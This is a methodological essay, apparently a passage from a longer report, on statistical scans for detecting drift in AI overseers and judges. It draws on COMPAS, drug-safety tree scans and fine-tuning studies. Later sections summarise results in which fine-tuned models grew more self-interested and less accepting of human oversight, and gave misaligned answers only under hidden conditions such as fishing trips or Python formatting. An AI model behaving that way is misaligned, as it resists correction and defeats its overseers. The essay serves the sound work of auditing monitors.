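A subgroup can include any set of values for each attribute, for example men who are under 25 or over 45, with any number of prior offences. An attribute with five values has 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty sets of values, so four such attributes produce 31⁴, or about 920,000, subgroups. A fifth raises the number to about 29 million.

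### Searching without trying everything

For a fixed q, each person's contribution to the score doesn't depend on who else is in the subgroup. With the other attributes held fixed, the program can therefore find the best set of age groups by calculating each group's contribution and keeping the positive ones. Speakman, Somanchi and colleagues (2016) call this property additive linear-time subset scanning in *Penalized Fast Subset Scanning*. They prove that the number of sets to check grows only in proportion to the number of values, although the number of possible sets doubles with each new value.

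The program optimises one attribute at a time until the score stops rising. Each step finds the best set for that attribute, but the search can stop at a subgroup that would improve only by changing two attributes at once. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to restart the search many times from random subgroups.

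Some subgroup will always have a high score, even if the predictions are perfect. To find out how high the top score gets by chance, Zhang and Neill simulated new outcomes from the predicted probabilities, ran the whole search again and recorded the top score. The p-value is the share of simulations whose top score is at least as high as the top score in the real data. The test needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons, because the program searches the simulated data as thoroughly as the real data.

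### What the search found in COMPAS

Zhang and Neill analysed the news organisation ProPublica's published records of 6,172 defendants. The COMPAS risk score sorts defendants into ten levels. For each level, they used the share of defendants who reoffended within two years as the predicted probability. The first scan found errors related to prior offences, so they revised the predictions to account for prior offences and scanned again.

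| Subgroup | Defendants | Predicted to reoffend | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan: more than five prior offences | 1,215 | 60% | 72% |
| First scan: no prior offences | 2,085 | 38% | 29% |
| Second scan: men under 25 | 1,101 | 50% | 60% |
| Second scan: women whose initial offence was a misdemeanour, at risk levels 2, 3, 6, 9 and 10 | 202 | 38% | 21% |

The p-value was below 0.005 for the young men and 0.035 for the women. The women's score of 16.0 corresponds to a z of about 5.7, which would have given a p-value below one in 100 million if Zhang and Neill had named this subgroup in advance. The actual p-value is much larger because it accounts for how widely they searched.

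The scan did not find significant errors along racial lines. ProPublica had reported that Black defendants were more likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk, but that is a separate question. Boxer and colleagues later built a scan that can address either question. It compares a subgroup of a protected class with the matching subgroup outside it. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44 percent of Black defendants high-risk, compared with 19 percent of others.

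An auditor must similarly choose between scanning for drift and scanning for disagreement with human labels, because the two scans may return different blocks. Boxer and colleagues' matched comparison also helps when an overseer has become more lenient everywhere, because an ordinary scan would then return a block containing almost every cell.

Zhang and Neill also found that a small subgroup can have a large effect on decisions. In loan repayment data, a standard statistical model overestimated the risk for 825 accounts, 1.7 percent of the total. Of the 496 accounts that the model ranked in the top 1 percent for risk, 470 came from this subgroup. After a correction to the subgroup's predicted odds, only 286 of its accounts remained in the top 1 percent.

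### From risk scores to verdicts

In a drift audit, the auditor could run the old snapshot several times on each case to estimate p, the probability that the case passes. That estimate is the prediction, and the new snapshot's verdict is the outcome. A single stored verdict per case is not enough, because p would then be exactly 0 or 1 and multiplying the odds by q would change nothing.

A simpler solution is to scan only the flips. If nothing has changed, each flip goes toward leniency with a probability of one half. For a block with F flips, of which L are toward leniency, the score becomes

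score = L log(2L/F) + (F − L) log(2(F − L)/F)

The auditor sets the score to zero if L is no more than half of F. The shifted cell in the worked audit has 26 lenient flips out of 36, so q is 26/10 = 2.6 and the score is 3.7. A block of twelve such cells has a score of 44.2.

A block consists of one or more case types, one or more overseers and one or more criteria. The worked audit has

(2⁴⁰ − 1) × (2³ − 1) × (2⁴ − 1) ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴

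possible blocks. The search is nevertheless easy. There are only 7 × 15 = 105 combinations of overseers and criteria. For each one, the auditor sorts the 40 case types by the share of flips that are lenient. The best block always consists of the types at the top of this list, so there are 40 candidates per combination and 4,200 in total. This finds the best block with certainty and needs no random restarts.

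Zhang and Neill's simulation drew each outcome independently, but verdicts on the same case may flip together. The auditor should therefore replace that step by shuffling the verdicts with the Westfall–Young method, then search the shuffled data for the highest score.

### When the scan helps

Suppose all twelve self-assessment cells have shifted by 8 points. If the cells are independent, the expected z for the block is 2.67 × √12 = 9.24. A Bonferroni correction for every possible block sets the threshold at 8.04, so the scan has about 88 percent power.

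A signal can still survive a correction for 10¹⁴ tests, because running 240 billion times as many tests as in the original audit raises the threshold only from 3.71 to 8.04. *Inhomogeneous Submatrix Detection* (2026) uses the same kind of bound in a theoretical study of shifted blocks in noisy tables, where the required score grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate blocks.

The program sorted the case types by their results to choose which 4,200 candidates to score, so it in effect searched all 10¹⁴ blocks. The auditor therefore cannot correct for only the 4,200. Even when nothing has changed, the best block will typically have a z above 5.

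The Bonferroni threshold is stricter than necessary because many blocks overlap and have similar scores. By a rough calculation, the simulated threshold would be between 6 and 7. A threshold of 6.5 would give over 99 percent power to detect the twelve-cell block.

The scan is worse than separate tests at detecting a single shifted cell. The expected z is still 2.67, but the threshold has more than doubled, to 8.04. Even if all 36 flips in the cell were toward leniency, z would be only 6, so no single cell could pass the threshold alone. Separate tests with a Bonferroni correction for 480 cells had 15 percent power.

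Zhang and Neill found the same trade-off in simulations. They made the predictions wrong for 100 observations and compared their scan with a lasso regression, a method that picks out a few influential combinations of attributes. The lasso did better when the error was in a single combination of two or three attributes. When they spread the same error over several related combinations, the scan detected it about 60 percent of the time and the lasso about 25 percent.

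The figure of 9.24 also depends heavily on the cells being independent. If each overseer's four criteria always flipped together, the correct z would be 4.6, below both thresholds. An auditor who ignored the correlation and used the threshold of 8.04 would raise a false alarm in most audits where nothing had changed.

### Penalties and thresholds for different sizes

The scan has little power to detect drift in small blocks because it uses one threshold for blocks of every size. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 of the audit's 40 case types but only 40 ways to choose one. Most of the correction therefore accounts for searching broad blocks, where the auditor may think drift is unlikely.

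*Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (Walther, 2022) reviews a solution for data in a sequence, such as daily counts, where a common threshold favours short time windows over long ones. Letting the threshold vary with window length restores most of the power for long windows and reduces it only slightly for short ones. Case types have no natural order, so a common threshold in a drift audit favours broad blocks over narrow ones, and power has to be restored for the narrow blocks instead.

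If the auditor reserves half of the 5 percent error budget for the 4,200 blocks that contain a single case type, the threshold for those blocks falls from 8.04 to 4.38, while the threshold for all other blocks rises only to 8.13. If one overseer has become more lenient about self-assessments on all four criteria, the expected z is 5.33, and the power to detect this change rises from under 1 percent to 83 percent.

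Another approach is to subtract a penalty from the score for each case type in the block. Speakman and colleagues show how to choose this penalty from the probability, before the audit, that a given case type has moved:

penalty = log((1 − probability) / probability)

If that probability is 1 in 40, the penalty is log 39, or 3.7. The search is still fast because each case type still adds a fixed amount for a given q. If case types move independently, the block with the highest penalised score is also the most probable. The auditor has to apply the same penalties in the simulated audits, or the p-value will be wrong.

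Penalties can also make a result easier to interpret. Without them, the two subgroups from Zhang and Neill's second scan were defined by four and five attributes and had scores of 28.6 and 17.0. Adding penalties removed race from both definitions and reduced them to two and three attributes, while the scores fell only to 24.5 and 16.0.

### Scanning a tree of categories

An auditor who can arrange the case types in a hierarchy can avoid most of the search, because the scan then considers only the hierarchy's branches. For example, an AI's assessments of its own code could fall under self-assessments, which fall under everything the overseer judges.

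Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician then at Harvard, proposed the tree-based scan statistic in 2003 to study deaths from occupational disease. Researchers now use it mainly to check the safety of drugs and vaccines. *Drug safety data mining with a tree-based scan statistic* (2013) explains that researchers do not know in advance whether a drug will cause a specific problem such as a mitral valve disorder, valve disorders in general or several kinds of heart disease. The scan tests all these levels at once. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* describes a range from paralytic ileus, a single diagnosis, to all diseases of the digestive system.

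*Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* gives a formula for the score. In a drift audit, let c be the number of lenient flips in a branch and x the number of all flips there, and let C and X be the totals for the whole tree:

score = c log(c/x) + (C − c) log((C − c)/(X − x))

The auditor takes the highest score among branches where the lenient share is larger than in the rest of the tree, and compares it with the highest scores from simulated data. Because this version compares each branch with the rest, it cannot detect a change that affects every case type equally. To detect that too, the auditor can compare each branch with an even split, as in the block scan.

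In the 2013 study, 24 of 732 groups of diagnoses were significant, but many overlapped, leaving ten separate categories. Five were known side effects, four were probably due to the illnesses patients took the drugs for, and one seemed worth investigating. A drift audit is likely to find similar overlap, because a large shift in one case type can make every branch above it significant.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, found 44 studies of the method, including 16 on vaccines and 10 on drugs. Eleven of the vaccine studies also scanned over time and compared each person with themselves. *Active surveillance for adverse events of influenza vaccine safety* describes this design. Researchers count diagnoses in a period of possible risk and compare that number with the count for the same people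 in another period. In a drift audit, frozen cases similarly allow each case to be compared with itself over time.

Suppose the auditor sorts the 40 case types into eight categories of five. The tree then has 49 branches, one for each case type, one for each category, and one for all the types together. Combining these branches with the 105 choices of overseers and criteria gives 5,145 blocks and a Bonferroni threshold of 4.27. The table compares the power of four methods when the affected cells have shifted by 8 points and all cells are independent.

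| What has moved | Separate cells (threshold 3.71) | Whole case types (3.02) | All blocks (8.04) | Tree (4.27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One self-assessment cell | 15% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Self-assessments, one overseer, all four criteria | 47% | 52% | under 1% | 86% |
| Self-assessments, all twelve cells | 86% | over 99% | 88% | over 99% |
| Six scattered case types, one overseer, two criteria | 86% | 35% | 88% | about 90% |

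The tree scan is the best general choice of the four unless the auditor expects a shift in a single cell. It does well even when the six affected case types are in different categories, because it has six chances to detect one of them. But it would usually find only one or two of the six, while the full scan would return a block containing most of them. With a simulated threshold, the full scan would also have more power than the tree scan in that row.

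### Why the edges of the block are uncertain

A significant result means that something in the data has moved, but not that every cell in the block has moved or that every cell outside it has stayed the same. In the COMPAS data, for example, the scan picked out women at risk levels 2, 3, 6, 9 and 10. There is no obvious reason why the score should be wrong at those levels but right at 4, 5, 7 and 8, so the scan probably included some levels and left out others because of noise.

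Suppose that in the worked audit one overseer has become 8 points more lenient on honesty for ten of the 40 case types. With q at 2.6, the scan includes a case type if at least 23 of its 36 flips are lenient. An affected type passes this test about 90 percent of the time and an unchanged one 6.6 percent. The block would therefore contain about nine of the ten affected types and two of the 30 unchanged ones.

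Boxer and colleagues measure this kind of accuracy by dividing the number of members in both the true and detected groups by the number in either. Here that is 9/12, or 0.75. The penalty of 3.7 would raise the requirement to 26 lenient flips and remove almost all the unchanged types from the block, but it would leave only about six of the ten affected ones, so accuracy would fall below 0.6. A large penalty makes sense only if wrongly including a case type is much worse than leaving one out.

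The block's edges are clearer when it covers more overseers and criteria. If all three overseers have shifted on all four criteria, each case type has 432 flips instead of 36, and an unchanged type would almost never have enough lenient flips to enter the block. *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (McFowland, Somanchi and Neill, 2018) proves a related result for a scan that compares people who received a treatment with those who did not. The scan recovers exactly the right group if the effect is strong enough and similar enough across that group. An overseer that has changed a lot on honesty and slightly on clarity may not meet the similarity condition.

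Their scan also compares whole distributions of outcomes, not only averages, so it could reveal an overseer that has started to avoid extreme scores.

The auditor can check which parts of a block matter by removing them one at a time. If the score hardly falls when the auditor removes one criterion, there is little evidence that this criterion moved. Mulang', Ogallo and colleagues (2021) developed a version of this check for medical data in *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets*. They rank the attributes that contribute most to a subgroup's score, then change their values until the subgroup no longer stands out.

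The estimated shift in the block is usually too large, as it is for a single cell that passes a strict threshold. When Zhang and Neill held out half of several datasets, the errors they had found went in the same direction in the held-out half but were smaller. An auditor should therefore confirm the drift in the block on fresh cases before deciding how serious it is.

### Searching for errors in language models

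Researchers have used related searches on language models, mostly to find errors rather than drift. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) applies subset scanning to a model's internal activity to look for a group of sentences and neurons that together behave unusually. More recent work usually looks for "slices", groups of inputs on which a model performs badly. *BehaviorBox* (2025) is closer to a drift audit because it looks for groups of inputs on which two language models perform differently.

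These methods can help when nobody has sorted the cases into types. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked an annotator to check whether selected errors belonged to the same slice. On several slices of a toxic-comment task, they achieved competitive accuracy with 2 to 10 percent of the available labels. An auditor could use a similar process to find new case types in one set of cases, then test them for drift in another.

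Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, studied how to tell whether a model's error rate really differs on a slice of the data or only appears to by chance. Their procedure, JANUS, compares the error rate on questions with and without a given property, such as a long text. It then shuffles the property's labels among the questions to see how large a difference chance would produce, and uses held-out questions to check any property that passes this test.

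They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on three sets of questions. On a set they had designed to include a difficult kind of question, JANUS confirmed six properties, five of them related to that difficulty. It confirmed none of the seven properties they tested on MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions, and none of the 41 on LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long texts. An ordinary slice search, which ranks groups by error rate, still found groups on LongBench v2 with error rates of 85 to 93 percent, compared with the model's overall error rate of 51 percent.

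The negative results are weak evidence that the errors have no pattern, because the three sets had only 115 to 160 questions each. In simulations at these sample sizes, JANUS detected a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10 percent of the time. Its power reached 80 percent only when the difference was about 36 to 47 points. A drift audit with 200 paired cases per cell can detect smaller shifts, but a scan of a few hundred cases in total would also have low power.

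The rate of false confirmations also depends on the number of shuffled properties used for comparison. When Repantis and colleagues removed every real pattern from the LongBench v2 data, JANUS still confirmed at least one property 8.4 percent of the time with 100 shuffled properties, but 3.7 percent of the time with 1,000. A drift auditor can avoid this problem by shuffling stored verdicts several thousand times, which requires no new calls to the overseer.

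## Fine-tuned models tested on several dispositions

After a search picks out a suspicious cell, the auditor can test it again on new cases. Kaplan did this in a study of how fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, changes dispositions such as a model's willingness to be shut down. The AI model that scored the replies did not change, so the results do not show that overseers drift. But a drift audit also compares two versions of a model on the same questions, and most of Kaplan's methods apply there too.

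Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on answers to 6,000 medical questions. Some versions were trained only on correct answers, and the rest on sets in which 1 to 100 percent of the answers were subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked each version about other subjects and measured how often its replies were aligned, such as when it turned down power it did not need.

Kaplan compares each harmful version with the version trained on correct answers, which isolates the effect of the harmful content. A drift auditor should compare with the old version, because the auditor wants the total change. The unmodified Qwen refused 87 percent of harmful requests, the correct-advice version 79 percent and the fully harmful version 62 percent. Kaplan's measure counts only the last 16 points or so of that 25-point fall.

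### A search, then a second test

A preliminary run covered seven dispositions with 47 questions, each in six wordings. Over all seven, the fully harmful version of Qwen was only 2.6 points less aligned, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. Self-interest had worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of human oversight by about 16, but combining all seven dispositions diluted these larger changes.

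Kaplan wrote 30 new questions for each of these two dispositions and tested again. Self-interest had worsened by 12 points, with a 95 percent interval from 8 to 17. A second fine-tune with a different random seed gave almost the same result. Acceptance of oversight had fallen by less than 3 points, which is within the noise.

### Why the first estimates were too large

When an auditor picks a cell because its estimate is large, noise has probably pushed that estimate up. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, give a formula for the average exaggeration. Let θ be the true shift divided by its standard error, and suppose the auditor reports only shifts whose z is above c in either direction. The average excess, in standard errors, is

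[φ(c − θ) + φ(c + θ) − 2θ(1 − Φ(c + θ))] / [2 − Φ(c − θ) − Φ(c + θ)]

where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. They prove that the exaggeration, as a share of the true shift, grows as power falls.

The interval for self-interest in the first run was about 7 to 30 points, which implies a standard error of about 6. If the true shift was 12 points, significant estimates would average more than 16. The oversight result was borderline, so its standard error was probably about 8. If the true shift there was 2.7 points, significant estimates would average about 19, about seven times the true shift.

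Selection may not explain the whole difference. The second run used different questions, and the first also included some tasks in which the model acted as an agent.

A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse. In the worked audit, estimates of the 8-point shift would average 8.8 points when they passed an uncorrected test and 12.7 when they passed Bonferroni's. For estimates that passed Bonferroni's test, the usual 95 percent interval would contain the true shift only 83 percent of the time.

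### Why fresh cases need no correction for the search

The noise in fresh verdicts is independent of the noise that made the cell stand out. If the cell has not drifted, its z on fresh cases has a 5 percent chance of exceeding 1.645, whether the auditor picked it from seven cells or from 10¹⁴ blocks. The auditor has to correct only for the number of cells retested. The new estimate is also not exaggerated, as long as the auditor reports it whatever the result.

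The fresh cases used for testing must be independent of those used in the search. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) keep all responses to one prompt on the same side of the split between search and test data, because similar responses on both sides would let the search influence the test. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses on a topic and proposes a difference between two versions of a model. A second model then tries to tell the versions apart on held-out prompts, using only that description. About 108 of 135 proposed differences passed for a Llama model retrained on another model's reasoning, and about 41 of 135 passed for a narrower edit to what a model knew.

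Nobody can count the differences that a language model might have proposed, so we can't correct for multiple comparisons by dividing 0.05 by that count. Testing the proposed differences on fresh cases solves this problem and also shows how unreliable the search can be on its own. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, asked AI agents to find patterns in other models' behaviour, such as when an image model draws too many cats of one colour. Without a statistical test, at least 40 percent of the patterns each method reported were false, judging by attempts to replicate them.

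Madras and colleagues then used half of the queries for the search and half for fresh tests. They applied a version of Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure for e-values (the betting totals from Li's monitor are e-values). This lowered the false discovery rate to about the intended 10 percent, but the agents made 36 percent fewer true discoveries on average.

Part of that loss comes from having to set a maximum number of hypotheses in advance. An agent that allows for 100 but tests only 40 faces a threshold 2.5 times as high as necessary. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested and finds more true patterns, but it restricts what the agent can learn from earlier results when choosing what to test next.

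### What splitting the cases costs

The two-stage audit described earlier added fresh cases to the original 8,000. If the total is fixed, the auditor must divide those 8,000 between the search and the second test. Suppose the auditor searches with 100 cases of each type and carries forward every cell with a z above 2.05, about ten in all. With half the cases, the expected z in the shifted cell falls from 2.67 to 1.89, so the search finds it 43 percent of the time. The table shows the overall power of three ways to finish the audit.

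| Design, with 8,000 cases in total | Power |
|---|---|
| No split, Bonferroni's correction for 480 tests | 15% |
| Test the ten cells on the other 100 cases of each type, correcting for ten | 11% |
| Test the ten cells on all 200 cases, correcting for 480 | 13% |
| Spend the other 4,000 cases only on the types that contain the ten cells | 40% |

A simple split is worse than no split, because lowering the threshold from 3.71 to 2.58 does not make up for leaving half of the evidence out of the final test. Geneticists therefore often keep the first-stage data, as in the third row. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* describes this design for 3,205 genes, with a correction for all of them. In simulations for *Robust Association Tests for the Replication of Genome-Wide Association Studies*, the design had up to 15.9 percent more power than testing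 on second-stage data alone when the effect was the same in both stages. But the final estimate is again exaggerated, because it includes the data used to select the gene.

Splitting helps when the auditor can choose which case types the second half covers. The ten cells belong to about nine case types, so each type receives about 450 fresh cases. The gain is larger if verdicts are scarce but new cases are easy to obtain. The same 96,000 pairs of verdicts, with half concentrated on the roughly 77 cells with a z above 1, would give about 76 percent power.

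Haupt, Castro and Nowak (2010), in *Distilled Sensing*, extend this idea by discarding about half of the candidates in each of several rounds. A fixed expected z is then enough to detect that something has shifted, whereas without such rounds the expected z needed to find a rare effect grows with the number of candidates. The fixed value in their theorem is always above 3.4, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a cell at 2.67, although the direct calculation shows a clear gain.

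If only the old overseer's stored verdicts remain, the auditor cannot collect more where they are needed and is limited to the first three rows.

### Checking the instrument

Kaplan first sampled every version twice to check that the measured differences were zero when nothing had changed. This check gave the 2 false alarms in 40 comparisons on self-interest mentioned earlier, 1 in 40 on oversight, and none on harmful requests. An auditor can do the same by having the old overseer judge the frozen cases twice.

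That test misses errors that affect both samples equally. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on a different server, it appeared 2.8 points less aligned than before, and the interval excluded zero. The two versions of an overseer should therefore run on the same system at the same time if possible.

An earlier study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), has a stronger check. It tested methods that make language models run faster, including one that provably leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. Any difference measured for that method had to come from the experiment itself, and the check exposed two defects. An auditor could similarly run the old overseer with all the software and prompts that the new one uses.

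The earlier study also included two methods already known to reduce quality. The instrument detected both, but the losses were about twice as large as predicted. An auditor testing an overseer could add an instruction to be lenient about self-assessments and check whether the audit detects the change.

Kaplan also gives the smallest drift that each comparison would detect 80 percent of the time with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level:

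minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

With 30 questions, the smallest reliably detectable shift in self-interest was about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on, but 8 to 11 points in Llama, whose replies varied more. Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many questions. In the worked audit, it is 8.4 points for a two-sided test of one cell. The one-sided Bonferroni threshold raises the multiplier on the standard error to 4.55 and the detectable shift to 13.7 points, well above the 8-point shift.

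Answers to rewordings of one question are not independent evidence, just as several verdicts on one case are not. Kaplan turned 30 questions on self-interest into 180 prompts by rewording them, and the correlation between wordings multiplied the variance by up to three. Kaplan therefore resamples whole questions with all their wordings. An auditor who makes 200 cases by rewording 40 should treat them as 40 cases.

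One of Kaplan's arguments does not carry over to an audit of an overseer. Kaplan points out that the scoring model's biases cancel out because it scores both versions in the same way, but in such an audit the judge is what may have changed.

### What a null result may hide

A result that is not significant may still be compatible with a large shift. Kaplan therefore reports the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90 percent interval. For the 75 percent harmful version of Qwen with reasoning on, self-interest drift was −1.2 points and the range was ±2.9. For the 25 percent version with reasoning off, drift was −4.7 points and the range was ±9.2. Neither result was significant, but only the first rules out a shift of 5 points. (Kaplan chose 5 points as a reference when planning the experiments but did not fix it as a formal bound. The earlier study did fix its bound in advance.)

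A narrow range for an average does little to limit how far any one cell could have moved. If the pooled shift in the worked audit were measured at exactly zero, its range would be ±0.23 points. That range would allow a shift 480 times as large in a single cell, or 108 points, which is more than any cell can move.

To claim that no cell has moved by 8 points or more, the auditor needs every cell's 90 percent interval to lie within ±8 points. This requires no correction for multiple comparisons, because every cell must pass. But with 200 cases per cell, about three in ten unchanged cells would fail. For an 80 percent chance that all 480 cells pass when none has moved, the auditor would need about 740 cases per cell.

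When an overseer rarely contradicts itself, the opposite problem occurs, and even a small shift can be statistically significant. Six flips toward leniency and none toward strictness in 200 cases give a one-sided p-value of 0.016, although the shift is only 3 percentage points. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which tests AI judges for bias, notes that almost every test would show a bias if significance were the only criterion. It therefore also requires a minimum number of changed verdicts beyond those expected by chance. The median judge from 2026 was biased in six of twelve tests when the minimum was 2 in 100, and in three when it was 10 in 100.

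### Many intervals, no correction

Kaplan describes no correction for multiple comparisons across the three question sets or the different shares of harmful data. The main results would hold with one. The interval for self-interest drift at 90 percent harmful data with reasoning on implies a z of about 3.6, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 100 comparisons.

Three weaker results would not remain significant after a correction for even five comparisons: a 6-point effect of risky financial advice on Qwen, a 5-point improvement after training on correct medical advice, and the difference between servers. They also stopped being significant when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, for example because the model had misunderstood the question.

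### A shift in only one condition

Qwen can reason step by step before it answers, and the user can switch this off. The table shows how many percentage points the same fine-tuned versions drifted on self-interest with reasoning on and off.

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
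| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75 percent, an auditor who tested only with reasoning on would get a precise null result and miss a shift of 30 points. Dropping the correction for multiple comparisons would not help, because the auditor would have no verdicts from the setting where the shift occurred.

In a separate experiment with the 75 percent version, 256 tokens of reasoning, often unfinished, reduced the measured drift from 21 points to 5. Meaningless filler of the same length seemed to reduce it too, but by less. Kaplan suggests, but did not test, that the fine-tuning mainly changed how the model answers directly, because the training examples contained no reasoning.

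Part of the effect is due to a ceiling, because reasoning raised even the correct-advice version from 84 to 97 percent aligned, leaving less room for differences to show. Frozen cases can have the same problem, because a case the old overseer always passes cannot flip toward leniency.

There is less evidence about verdicts. Madur (*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, 2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning on and off. Agreement between the models was almost the same in both settings, but individual models changed 1 to 9 percent of their verdicts. Some of those changes are probably noise, since verdicts also varied between repeated runs on up to 7 of the scenarios. Madur did not compare versions of a model, so the study cannot show whether an overseer would drift in only one setting.

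A change can also appear only under other conditions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 20 percent of the training data was insecure code. The model behaved well on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 22 percent of the time when told to format them as Python code.

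Testing each cell of the worked audit with reasoning on and off would double the number of cells to 960 and raise the Bonferroni threshold from 3.71 to 3.88. The power to detect an 8-point shift in a single cell would fall from 15 to 11 percent, but a 30-point shift would almost always raise an alarm. The main drawback is that the audit would need twice as many verdicts.

An auditor can list the reasoning settings and output formats in which an overseer works, but would be unlikely to think of a condition such as fishing trips. Kaplan suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use, which would include such conditions about as often as they occur. But a condition that occurs in 2 percent of cases supplies only four of the 200 in a cell, and even a 30-point shift in those four would move the cell's average by 0.6 points.
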